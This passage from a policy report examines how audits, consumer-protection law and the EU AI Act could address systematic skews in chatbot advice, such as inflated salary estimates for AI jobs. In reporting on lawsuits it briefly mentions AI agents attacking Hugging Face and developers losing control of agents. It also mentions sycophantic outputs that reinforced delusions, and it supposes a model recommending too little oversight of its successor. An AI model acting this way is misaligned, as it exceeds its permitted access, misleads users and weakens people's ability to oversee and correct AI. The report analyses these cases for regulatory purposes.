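*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by several researchers with direct experience of the system, reports that significant barriers to access remain. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for the same failure.

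But the system can work for questions about AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using its access to non-public data to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites.

A four-month wait is too long for testing every new model. Academics could run the API test at each release and use DSA data for a yearly study of what people actually ask.

Researchers could study the consumer product more quickly by collecting chats from volunteers. ChatGPT users can download their own conversations, so a university could recruit 1,000 people to share their advice-related chats every three months. These chats would reflect the effects of memory and hidden instructions. But the volunteers may not be typical users, and their questions would differ too much to replace matched pairs of questions.

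### How academic audits could become recurring

Repeating an audit does little for an academic's career. Most grants last only a few years, and the student who wrote the code often leaves before the grant ends. Journals prefer new results, so a tenth round that found no change would be hard to publish, even though a regulator would find it useful. Bo and colleagues did repeat their tests after about eighteen months, but they published both rounds in the same paper.

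Developers also withdraw old closed models, after which nobody outside the company can repeat a test on them. Anyone who keeps a copy of the open-weight models in the Bar-Ilan study can test them again in ten years. Trabelsi and colleagues reached the closed models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to developers, so repeating their exact setup also depends on OpenRouter.

An auditor should save every answer with its date and model version, and test the old and new versions side by side while both are available. Otherwise a developer could dispute a finding about a withdrawn model and nobody could settle the argument.

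A standing observatory could do this work if a funder paid for the series of tests rather than for individual papers. The General Social Survey is a precedent. NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972 with money from the US National Science Foundation, and keeps many questions unchanged so that researchers can track American attitudes over decades. An observatory for AI advice could publish the results of every round on its website, even when it found nothing, and leave journal articles to anyone who wanted to analyse the data.

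A public body could instead commission a panel of universities. Two teams would run each round separately, so a developer could not easily blame the result on one team's mistake. When a contract ended, the outgoing and incoming teams would run one round together to keep results comparable over time. The contract would have to guarantee the teams' right to publish, because the public body might dislike a result as much as a developer would. If a consumer agency commissioned the work, the findings would also go straight to a body with legal powers that academics lack.

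Both arrangements would work better with a shared test bank containing the matched jobs, rules for generating new questions, paraphrases and scoring code. A small team could then run a round without building its own test. The international network of government AI institutes, now called NAAIMES, has taken a step in this direction by publishing guidance for outside evaluators on running existing automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026). That guidance deals mostly with capabilities, so a test bank for leans would need extra rules on reference points and the effects of rewording.

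The people who maintain the question bank could keep new questions out of training data by withholding them until the audit round was over, as long as someone outside the universities kept a sealed copy to prove that nobody had altered them.

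## Could consumer-protection agencies run them, and what could they order?

Consumer-protection agencies, unlike universities, can demand a developer's internal documents and take the developer to court. Their remit also extends beyond security. In the United States, the main ones are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general.

### Covert tests of human advisers

Regulators and researchers have long checked human advisers by sending people who pretend to be clients. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors on 284 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area in 2008. Each auditor presented one of four portfolios. One held investments picked for their recent returns, one held a large block of shares in the client's employer, one held cheap index funds and one was all cash.

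The index-fund portfolio was already well diversified, so a disinterested adviser had little reason to change it. The advisers still pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees. They encouraged clients to buy active funds in nearly half of all visits and index funds in only 7.5%. They also often encouraged clients' return-chasing, a mistake that earns advisers money.

Because the portfolios differed, Mullainathan and colleagues could tell whether advisers had a lean or only wanted to please. Advisers who only wanted to please would have praised the index funds too. An auditor could test a chatbot the same way, posing as some students who plan to study AI and others who plan to study nursing, then checking whether the advice steers both groups toward AI.

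In 2012 Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), arranged 231 mystery-shopping visits to six large banks and building societies. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the visits, and in another 15% they collected too little information for anyone to judge whether their advice was suitable. The exercise led to an investigation of Santander UK, and in 2014 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined the bank about £12.4 million.

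A chatbot is easier to test in secret than a bank, since an agency can ask it the same question thousands of times without training actors to pose as customers. But the legal case is harder to make, because a chatbot that discusses careers doesn't have the specific duty to give suitable advice that British financial advisers have. A consumer agency would have to show that the lean breaks the general law on misleading or unfair practices.

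### Is a lean deceptive?

Under a policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a business practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It involves a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product or service.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money, so its test could cover an unintended lean. This is an inference, because the FTC has not publicly brought a case over a lean in advice.

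In the Bar-Ilan study's job-title swap, the AI title added roughly $9,000 more on a $120,000 salary estimate than the recorded pay gap would justify. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because Trabelsi and colleagues report that the confidence interval for the recorded gap ends at 4.01%, while the interval for the models' response starts at 8.99%.

A developer could reply that nobody knows the true salary for a job whose title has been swapped, so the FTC would also need the study's comparison with recorded wages to show that estimates for AI jobs are too high.

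The developer's better argument is that it never made a claim about the salary. The model generated the figure in response to a question, and the product warned that it could make mistakes. The hardest question in the case is probably whether a chatbot's answer counts as a statement by the company. The FTC could instead rely on an omission, but it treats silence as deceptive mainly when the silence makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that advertised its chatbot for career planning, knew of the lean and did not mention it would therefore be at greater legal risk than one that had never mentioned careers.

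The second condition is easier to meet. A reasonable user does not expect a salary estimate to be exact, but has no reason to expect the errors to favor AI jobs, and would not learn this from a general warning about mistakes. If the chatbot were marketed to students, the FTC would ask how a reasonable student would understand its answers.

Materiality is hard to show for career advice because the test concerns choices about products and services, and a job is neither, even though an extra $9,000 a year would matter to most people choosing a career. But a paid university course is a service, and so is the chatbot subscription. The FTC could survey subscribers on whether they would have paid for the chatbot if they had known about the lean.

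### Claims of objectivity

The case is much simpler if the developer has advertised the model's advice as objective or unbiased. The FTC can then challenge the developer's own claim without settling who is responsible for what the model says. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the developer would have to show what testing it had done.

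The FTC has already brought similar cases. In December 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, for claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. Both companies had to stop making such claims unless they had reliable evidence. Neither product gave advice, but an audit showing that an AI advisor leans would similarly contradict a claim that its advice is impartial.

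Vague claims carry less legal risk for developers than specific ones. Elon Musk has called Grok, one of the 11 models in the Bar-Ilan study, "maximally truth-seeking". A court might treat that as puffery, a boast that no reasonable customer takes literally. A claim such as "Our salary estimates are unbiased" would be much easier to test. A promise in a model specification might fall between the two.

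A developer that promises impartiality and falls slightly short is easier to sue than one that promises nothing, so lawyers may advise developers to delete the promise. Users would then get the same skewed advice and have a weaker case. The FTC's unfairness test partly addresses this problem because it does not depend on what the company claimed.

### Is a lean unfair?

A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

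The main obstacle is proving injury. The FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which fits a lean in a widely used chatbot. But the FTC must also show that the harm is likely, and people often discover that a salary estimate was wrong. Someone applying for an AI job learns the real salary when the offer arrives, although someone who picks a degree because of the estimate may not find out for years, after paying tuition.

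An agency could estimate the total injury like this:

injury = people who ask × share who change their choice × average loss

Suppose a million Americans a year ask a chatbot about pay before choosing a course, and one in 200 picks a course that leaves them $5,000 worse off. The injury would be $25 million a year. An agency could get the number of people who ask from the developer's records, but the $25 million is only an illustration because nobody has measured the share who pick a worse course. The agency could measure that share by giving corrected salary figures to half of a group of volunteers and comparing which courses the two halves choose.

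The FTC has a better case on avoidability, because users cannot see a lean in one conversation or escape it by switching chatbots. The developer could point out that the US government publishes free wage statistics, but people ask a chatbot partly to avoid looking things up, and those who do not know about the lean have no reason to check.

When the FTC weighs benefits, it would be fairer to compare the chatbot with the lean to the same chatbot without it than to count everything useful about the chatbot, as the developer would want. Inflated salary estimates do not seem to benefit anyone except perhaps people selling AI courses. Retraining a model to correct them, however, could make other answers worse. A less disruptive correction might be to have the chatbot look up official wages before it answers. The Bar-Ilan researchers tested models without search, so the FTC would first need to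 check whether the consumer product already looks up wages.

### EU and UK law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers much of the same conduct. It bans businesses from misleading the average consumer in ways likely to cause a "transactional decision" the consumer would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include buying or keeping a product, but probably not accepting a job. As in the United States, an agency's easiest route would be to argue that a false claim of impartiality led people to subscribe to the chatbot or keep using it.

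The directive lets authorities require a company to prove its factual claims, and treat the claims as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate. A separate EU regulation from 2017 lets national consumer authorities make test purchases under a false identity. They also carry out joint "sweeps", checking the same kind of business in several countries at the same time. A sweep that tested chatbots in 20 or more languages could reveal whether a lean is stronger in some languages than in others, as CAISI found with political narratives in DeepSeek's English and Chinese answers. For serious infringements across several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

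In April 2025, Britain replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The ban on misleading practices is similar, but enforcement is much stronger. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The CMA does not share the UK AI Security Institute's focus on security, and it could use an audit from a university or the institute as evidence. It is again an inference that either the EU or the UK rules apply to a lean.

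### Current action against AI developers

US agencies are already using consumer law against AI developers, though mostly over safety. The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each received a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

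The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to leans, because any claim of objective advice would appear there. But no public account of the demands mentions a lean.

Eight state attorneys general went further on 14 October 2026, when they sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) describes suits based on consumer fraud laws and on allegedly misleading statements about safety. OpenAI replied that it had built safety protections for children and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

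These suits could help settle whether consumer law makes a developer responsible for the advice its chatbot gives. They are also easier to explain to a court than a suit about a lean would be, because a parent can describe what a chatbot told a child, while an inflated salary estimate shows up only in a comparison of many answers.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, is closer to a case about broken promises. It concerns the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. If a court accepts that public statements about testing can break consumer law, statements about impartial advice could plausibly do so too.

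The case also shows the limits of subpoena power. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI did acknowledge to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, after disclosing 27 publicly. An audit of how an AI advisor leans depends less on the developer's cooperation because the agency can collect the advisor's answers itself. The agency would need documents only to find out what the developer knew and when.

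### What the attorneys general asked for in December 2025

In December 2025, a group of Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* gives the number of states and territories behind the letter in its title. They did ask for independent audits. They wanted developers to:

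- submit models to third-party audits that state and federal regulators could review
- let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release, without retaliation, and publish without the company's approval
- report publicly the areas where models could show bias, sycophancy or delusions
- recall products if they could not stop dangerous outputs
- notify users who had seen potentially harmful ones

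The letter defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". Read literally, this definition covers an inflated salary estimate. But the letter's examples are about suicide, violence and the grooming of children, so a developer could reasonably say that the attorneys general did not have careers advice in mind. A test for sycophancy might also miss a lean.

The Attorneys General asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026 and warned that failing to add safeguards might break state law. Because the letter is not an order, refusing an audit would not by itself break the law, but a company that refused would find it harder to argue in court later that nobody had raised the problem. The request for pre-release access goes further than Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice, which applies only after release.

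### Fines, orders and settlements

California is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, Xinhua reported. That last amount sounds trivial for OpenAI, but the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 100,000 Californians who saw a false claim of impartiality, the penalty would be:

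100,000 × $2,500 = $250 million

Courts have accepted large counts of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. This gives an agency another reason to base its case on advertising.

The FTC is weaker at first because it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of winning refunds directly in court. It normally gets an order banning the practice instead. But a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, and FTC orders often last 20 years. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

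An order can also require recurring audits. The FTC's 2011 privacy settlement with Google required an independent privacy audit every two years for 20 years. An agency could similarly require an auditor to run the same salary test on each new model release. The findings would then be binding, because ignoring them could violate the order.

Facebook's experience shows how such an audit can fail. Under the 2012 order, Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls, and PwC concluded in 2017 that they were working effectively. The assessment covered the period in which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. Facebook paid for the assessment, an arrangement that worked poorly in the Gujarat experiment.

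In August 2026, Meta agreed to a stricter kind of audit when it settled with 52 attorneys general over claims about teenagers' safety. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the company does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

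The settlement also requires Meta to meet set levels of accuracy when it estimates users' ages. This suggests that attorneys general can negotiate the kind of numerical standard that New York City left out of its hiring law. In a settlement about careers advice, the standard could be a maximum gap between the errors for AI jobs and those for non-AI jobs.

Secrecy is the main weakness of the Meta deal. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. An audit of chatbot advice contains little that needs protecting, so an agency should insist on publication. According to the California Attorney General, a court order will also bar Meta from making further misleading statements. A similar order could bar an AI developer from making misleading claims about how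 impartial its advice is.

### Regular tests by agencies with few technical staff

Consumer agencies mostly act after complaints or news reports, but people rarely complain about a lean they cannot see. An agency that won a case in 2027 also might not check the new model the developer released in 2028. Settlements solve these problems only for companies an agency has already pursued.

The FTC has run tests outside court cases, though. Between 2000 and 2013, it repeatedly sent unaccompanied teenagers into shops to try to buy video games rated for people aged 17 and over. In 2000, 85% succeeded, and by 2013 only 13% did. The ratings were voluntary, so federal law did not require the shops to refuse them. Publicity may not have caused the improvement, since retailers and the games industry also tightened their policies over those years. But the surveys show that a consumer agency can repeat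 one test for more than a decade and publish the results even when nobody has broken the law.

The FTC can also order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies that offer companion chatbots. It could ask developers every year whether they test for leans, what they found and what they changed.

Staffing is a more practical problem. The FTC has fewer than 1,500 employees to cover competition and consumer protection across the US economy, and only a small number are technologists. Many state offices have even fewer. None is likely to keep a team of statisticians and labour economists just to test chatbots.

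A consumer-protection agency could hire a university to run the tests cheaply instead of running them itself. The agency's staff would still have to understand the result well enough to defend it when the developer's experts attacked the reference point. States could share the expense, as they did in the Meta case. A joint contract would also give the university some protection if one attorney general disliked a finding.

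### Political independence

These agencies do not depend on a developer for access or fees, but their leaders are politicians or political appointees. State attorneys general are mostly elected. Seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, although attorneys general from both parties signed the December 2025 letter. Curi reported that Anthropic has told investors to expect continued disproportionate scrutiny from the government. The company has an interest in saying so, but an agency that tested only a developer out of favor with the White House would give a misleading picture of the industry.

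Testing all the large developers with the same questions would reduce the problem. Each company would see its rivals' results, and if an agency sued only one of several companies with similar leans, it would have to explain why.

### Governments and large firms

Consumer law protects people who buy or use products for private purposes. The EU and UK rules on unfair practices do not cover people acting for a business. The FTC has protected small businesses from deception, but a large company or a government would usually have to rely on its contract. Consumer agencies are therefore the wrong bodies to audit military advice, and they could do little directly about the advice a manager gets on which work to automate.

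A consumer case could still help these customers indirectly. They would probably benefit if the developer removed a lean by changing how it trained the underlying model, but not if it only added an instruction to the consumer chatbot. An agency's order could require the developer to report which it had done. Large customers can also afford to run the test themselves, and they can refuse to renew a contract if they dislike the results.

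### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control speech. A developer could argue that a chatbot's recommendations are speech and that an agency order to change them is censorship. Earlier cases offer some support for this argument. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its book about mushrooms. In 2014 a federal judge in New York ruled that the First Amendment protected the search engine Baidu's choice of results.

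Chatbots may be different, because no human editor chooses the answer. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. The attorneys general cited that ruling in their December letter. The parties later settled, so the case produced no appeals court decision on the question.

The objection is serious because officials can use consumer law to push chatbots toward opinions they prefer. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that this might be a deceptive business practice. No official record can show the correct ranking of presidents, so a court hearing such a case would have to judge a political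 opinion.

Salary estimates carry less of that risk, because an agency can compare them with recorded wages. The agency can reduce the risk further by choosing carefully what to target and what to order. Misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection, so an order to stop claiming that advice is unbiased would be relatively safe. US courts also allow some requirements to disclose plain facts, which might cover a notice that the chatbot has overestimated pay for AI jobs by a stated amount. An order to correct the estimates themselves would be harder to defend. An order to recommend AI less often would be harder still without an agreed reference point for how often the chatbot should recommend it.

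## Does a lean in advice count as a systemic risk under EU rules?

Consumer law mainly covers what a company tells its customers. The EU's AI Act also regulates the model behind the product, but its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to systemic risks. Neither the AI Office nor a court is known to have decided whether a lean in advice can be a systemic risk, so any answer has to be inferred from the wording of the Act and the Code of Practice.

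### Why the classification matters

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has transparency and copyright duties. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have them if its training computation exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. CSET includes GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the class, so today's flagship models presumably belong to it too.

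Even then, the developer has to address only the systemic risks that the model poses. If a lean is unrelated to those risks, the developer could examine the model's knowledge of weapons in detail and never look at its careers advice.

Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must:

- be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models
- have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole
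- be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

A lean can clearly spread in this way, since a chatbot that a careers service builds on a leading model will probably have the same lean as the model. The impact on the market is harder to show, because nobody has measured how many decisions a lean changes. The most disputed point is whether a lean is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

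*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Code of Practice requires developers to identify systemic risks in two ways. They must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks and check them against the definition of systemic risk. If a lean belonged to one of the four, a developer would find it hard to leave out. Weapons and cyberattacks have little to do with everyday advice, but manipulation and loss of control need a closer look.

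### Harmful manipulation

The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It can work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Parts of the code fit a lean well. Its glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, defines deception as including model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". That wording does not require intent, and a model that keeps overestimating the pay for AI jobs systematically produces false beliefs. The code also places particular emphasis on influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and nobody can detect a lean from a single conversation.

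But distortion through deception is not enough. It must also be strategic, and someone or something must target the people affected. A lean that a model picked up from enthusiastic articles about AI is not strategic and targets no one. A model could pursue a strategy of its own, but nothing in the research on pro-AI leans suggests that the models are trying to move people into AI careers.

Researchers who have tried to apply the code also take harmful manipulation to mean something more dramatic than a lean in advice. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) notes that the code does not map its four specified risks to particular capabilities and propensities, so its expert team made their own mapping. In that mapping, harmful manipulation covers large-scale deception, political interference and social destabilisation.

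The reference to high-stakes decision-makers may not cover advice that officials ask for. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* recounts that observers worked out the formula behind the US tariffs of April 2025 and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. This does not prove that officials used a chatbot, and if they did, they went to it themselves and nobody targeted them.

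The answer changes if someone creates or exploits a lean on purpose. A developer might train its model to steer voters toward one party, or a foreign government might plant thousands of web pages to influence what models recommend. Both efforts would be strategic and could reach a large population. An investigator would need internal documents or training data, as well as an audit, to prove intent.

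### Loss of control

Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An ordinary lean does not meet this definition, because a developer that discovers one can retrain the model, give it an added instruction or withdraw it.

There are two arguments for including it anyway. One is that the code lists misalignment with human intent as a possible source of this risk, and a lean that nobody wanted is arguably a small misalignment. But a misaligned model doesn't necessarily pose this risk. It can be wrong about salaries and remain entirely under its developer's control.

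The other argument is that advice to automate could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But the code's definition of loss of control is about control over a model, and a society can become dependent on models that their developers can still switch off.

A lean would come much closer to this category if the advice concerned the oversight of AI. If a developer's staff asked a model how much human review its successor needs, and the model consistently recommended too little, its lean could directly weaken their ability to control the next model. The code already requires developers to report to the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. An audit of advice about oversight would therefore fit the code better than an audit of careers advice.

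### Other systemic risks

To identify risks beyond the four specified ones, developers start from five broad types in Appendix 1.1 of the code: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples that developers must draw on when they list possible risks. Three of these could cover a lean in advice: risks to democratic processes, risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power.

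The best evidence concerns democratic processes. In October 2025, before a national election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested the voting advice of several chatbots, including ones from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots suggested either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*. They rarely mentioned some other parties, such as the centre-right CDA, even when a user's answers closely matched the party's programme.

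This is a lean in the full sense, because the authority could compare the advice with what each user had said. It is also odd, because the two favored parties are political opponents. The authority said the bias was unintentional and blamed the way chatbots work. It still contended that the advice might violate the AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI*, but its view does not bind the AI Office.

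The history of the code gives this reading some support. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected that a draft of the code made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they insisted are systemic risks. Under the final version, developers must at least consider these risks, but can still conclude that a particular one does not meet the definition.

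Economic security is a less certain fit, partly because the code does not define it. In EU policy the term usually refers to supply chains, critical infrastructure, technology leakage and pressure from foreign governments. A lean in careers advice has little to do with any of these. A lean toward automation is more relevant, because it could make European companies more dependent on a few foreign AI suppliers. But showing this would require evidence that companies follow the advice and would otherwise have automated less.

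The argument that a lean in advice could concentrate power is similar but has more steps. Advice that overrates AI could bring more customers, money and influence to the few companies that build the leading models. An audit of advice couldn't establish this effect, because too many other things affect those companies' growth. The argument would be stronger if each company's advisor favored that company's own products.

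### Propensities as sources of risk

Appendix 1.3.2 of the code lists propensities that can be sources of systemic risk, including discriminatory bias, a lack of reliable performance and a tendency to produce misinformation. Inflated salary estimates fit the entries on misinformation and reliability fairly well. They fit "discriminatory bias" less well, although that entry would cover the preferences for certain doctors' names that Gillani and Baig found.

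The list is explicitly incomplete, so a lean could count as a source even if it matched none of the entries exactly. *Recital 110* (Future of Life Institute), in the Act's explanatory introduction, also lists a model's reliability and fairness among the factors that influence systemic risk.

Under the code, a source is something that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or together with other factors, so an auditor who had measured a lean would still have to describe the harm it could lead to. For the salary result, the auditor might describe how hundreds of thousands of students could choose AI courses because of inflated estimates, graduate into a crowded market and leave other professions short of staff. The developer could then dispute each step. Still, auditors can cite the code's list of sources if a developer wants to look only at what its model can do.

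### The objection that weaker models lean too

A developer's best defence is that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Trabelsi and colleagues found a lean toward AI in all 11 models they tested, including the seven open-weight ones. If less advanced models also lean, the lean does not seem specific to advanced capabilities. Bo and colleagues' results also support this defence, since the lean toward algorithms in their betting task shrank as the models improved.

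The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter support a narrow reading. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, they said the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, and they urged the Commission to say that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

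The evidence from the 11 models is slightly less damaging than it looks, because open-weight models can be powerful. Some of the seven open-weight models may exceed the Act's computing threshold. A better test would compare the salary estimates of very small models with those of the largest.

Suppose, though, that small models lean just as much. There are three replies.

The first is reach. Under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach. Recital 111 goes further, treating a model as presenting systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach. On that basis, a lean in a chatbot with more than a hundred million European users could qualify as a systemic risk regardless of what happens in smaller models.

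However, Recital 111 explains which models belong in the class, and a recital cannot override an article. The definition in Article 3 mentions reach only as a way of showing market impact. Appendix 1.2 of the code lists specificity, market impact and spread as essential characteristics, so a risk needs all three. It lists reach only as a contributing characteristic, along with others such as speed and difficulty of reversal. A poor choice of degree is hard to reverse, but that cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to fall into the class.

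A better reply is that the risk depends on how much people rely on the advice, as well as on the lean itself. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Suppose a weak model and an advanced one overestimate AI salaries by the same amount, and a million people consult each. If 5% act on the weak model's advice and 30% on the advanced model's, the lean affects 50,000 decisions through the weak model and 300,000 through the advanced one. Most of the risk therefore comes from the advanced model, because people trust it more.

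The figures are invented, but growing reliance is a real concern. In November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group warned that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). We lack evidence that people follow a model's advice more often because the model is more capable, rather than because it is free or already on their phones. Researchers could test this by giving participants the same skewed advice from models of different ability and counting how many follow it.

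The code's list of propensities also supports this argument. It includes inventing facts and discriminatory bias, which small, old models also show, often more than the leading ones. If a propensity had to be unique to advanced models, the code could hardly list these two as sources of systemic risk. It makes more sense to require that the resulting risk, rather than the propensity, be specific to advanced models.

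The remaining reply is that the code's terms must be interpreted by their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and under it developers should take adoption trends into account. Both are reasons to investigate a lean whose effects nobody has measured. But where Appendix 1 is unclear, developers must read it in light of the Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Interpreting the code by its purpose can help with a vague term such as "economic security", but it cannot remove that requirement, because the Act itself sets it.

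### How Measure 4.1 would set a limit

If a developer did accept that a lean was part of a systemic risk, it would have to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 of the code normally requires risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on a model's capabilities. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. Developers may add propensities to a tier's definition, but they cannot leave capabilities out.

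Such tiers are poorly suited to tracking a lean. A model may become much better at estimating salaries in general while the gap between AI jobs and other jobs stays the same, and a tier based on its skill would reflect the improvement but not the remaining lean.

The measure allows other criteria if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four specified ones. This gives an auditor a reason to prefer that a lean be treated as a risk from the open list rather than as harmful manipulation. The developer could then limit the size of the lean directly, for example to 3 percentage points in the salary test. If the lean counted as harmful manipulation, the developer would have to start from the model's ability to persuade or deceive.

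The developer would also have to include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the difference between results from the API and from the consumer product. With a limit of 3 points and a margin of 1, a measured lean of 2.5 points would be too high.

The code is weak here because developers choose their own limits. As CSET notes, they must set them in advance, which stops them from relaxing a limit just before a release. But a developer could set a limit of 20 points from the start, and every model in the Bar-Ilan salary test would pass. The developer would have to explain to the AI Office why 20 points was acceptable, which could be embarrassing, but the code contains no figure that would rule it out.

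### The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some AI systems altogether, whether or not the model behind them poses a systemic risk. General-purpose chatbots can fall under it. Four conditions must all hold:

- A company or other body puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
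- These have the objective or "the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" removes the need to prove that a lean was intended. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour, but lawmakers broadened it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

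The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that a system can break the ban without any human intending it to. A model might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly during training. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest similar origins for the lean toward AI.

One of the Commission's examples concerns advice. A well-being chatbot meant to promote a healthy lifestyle encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The Commission considers this prohibited if the developer has not taken suitable precautions, even though the developer did not intend the chatbot to behave that way.

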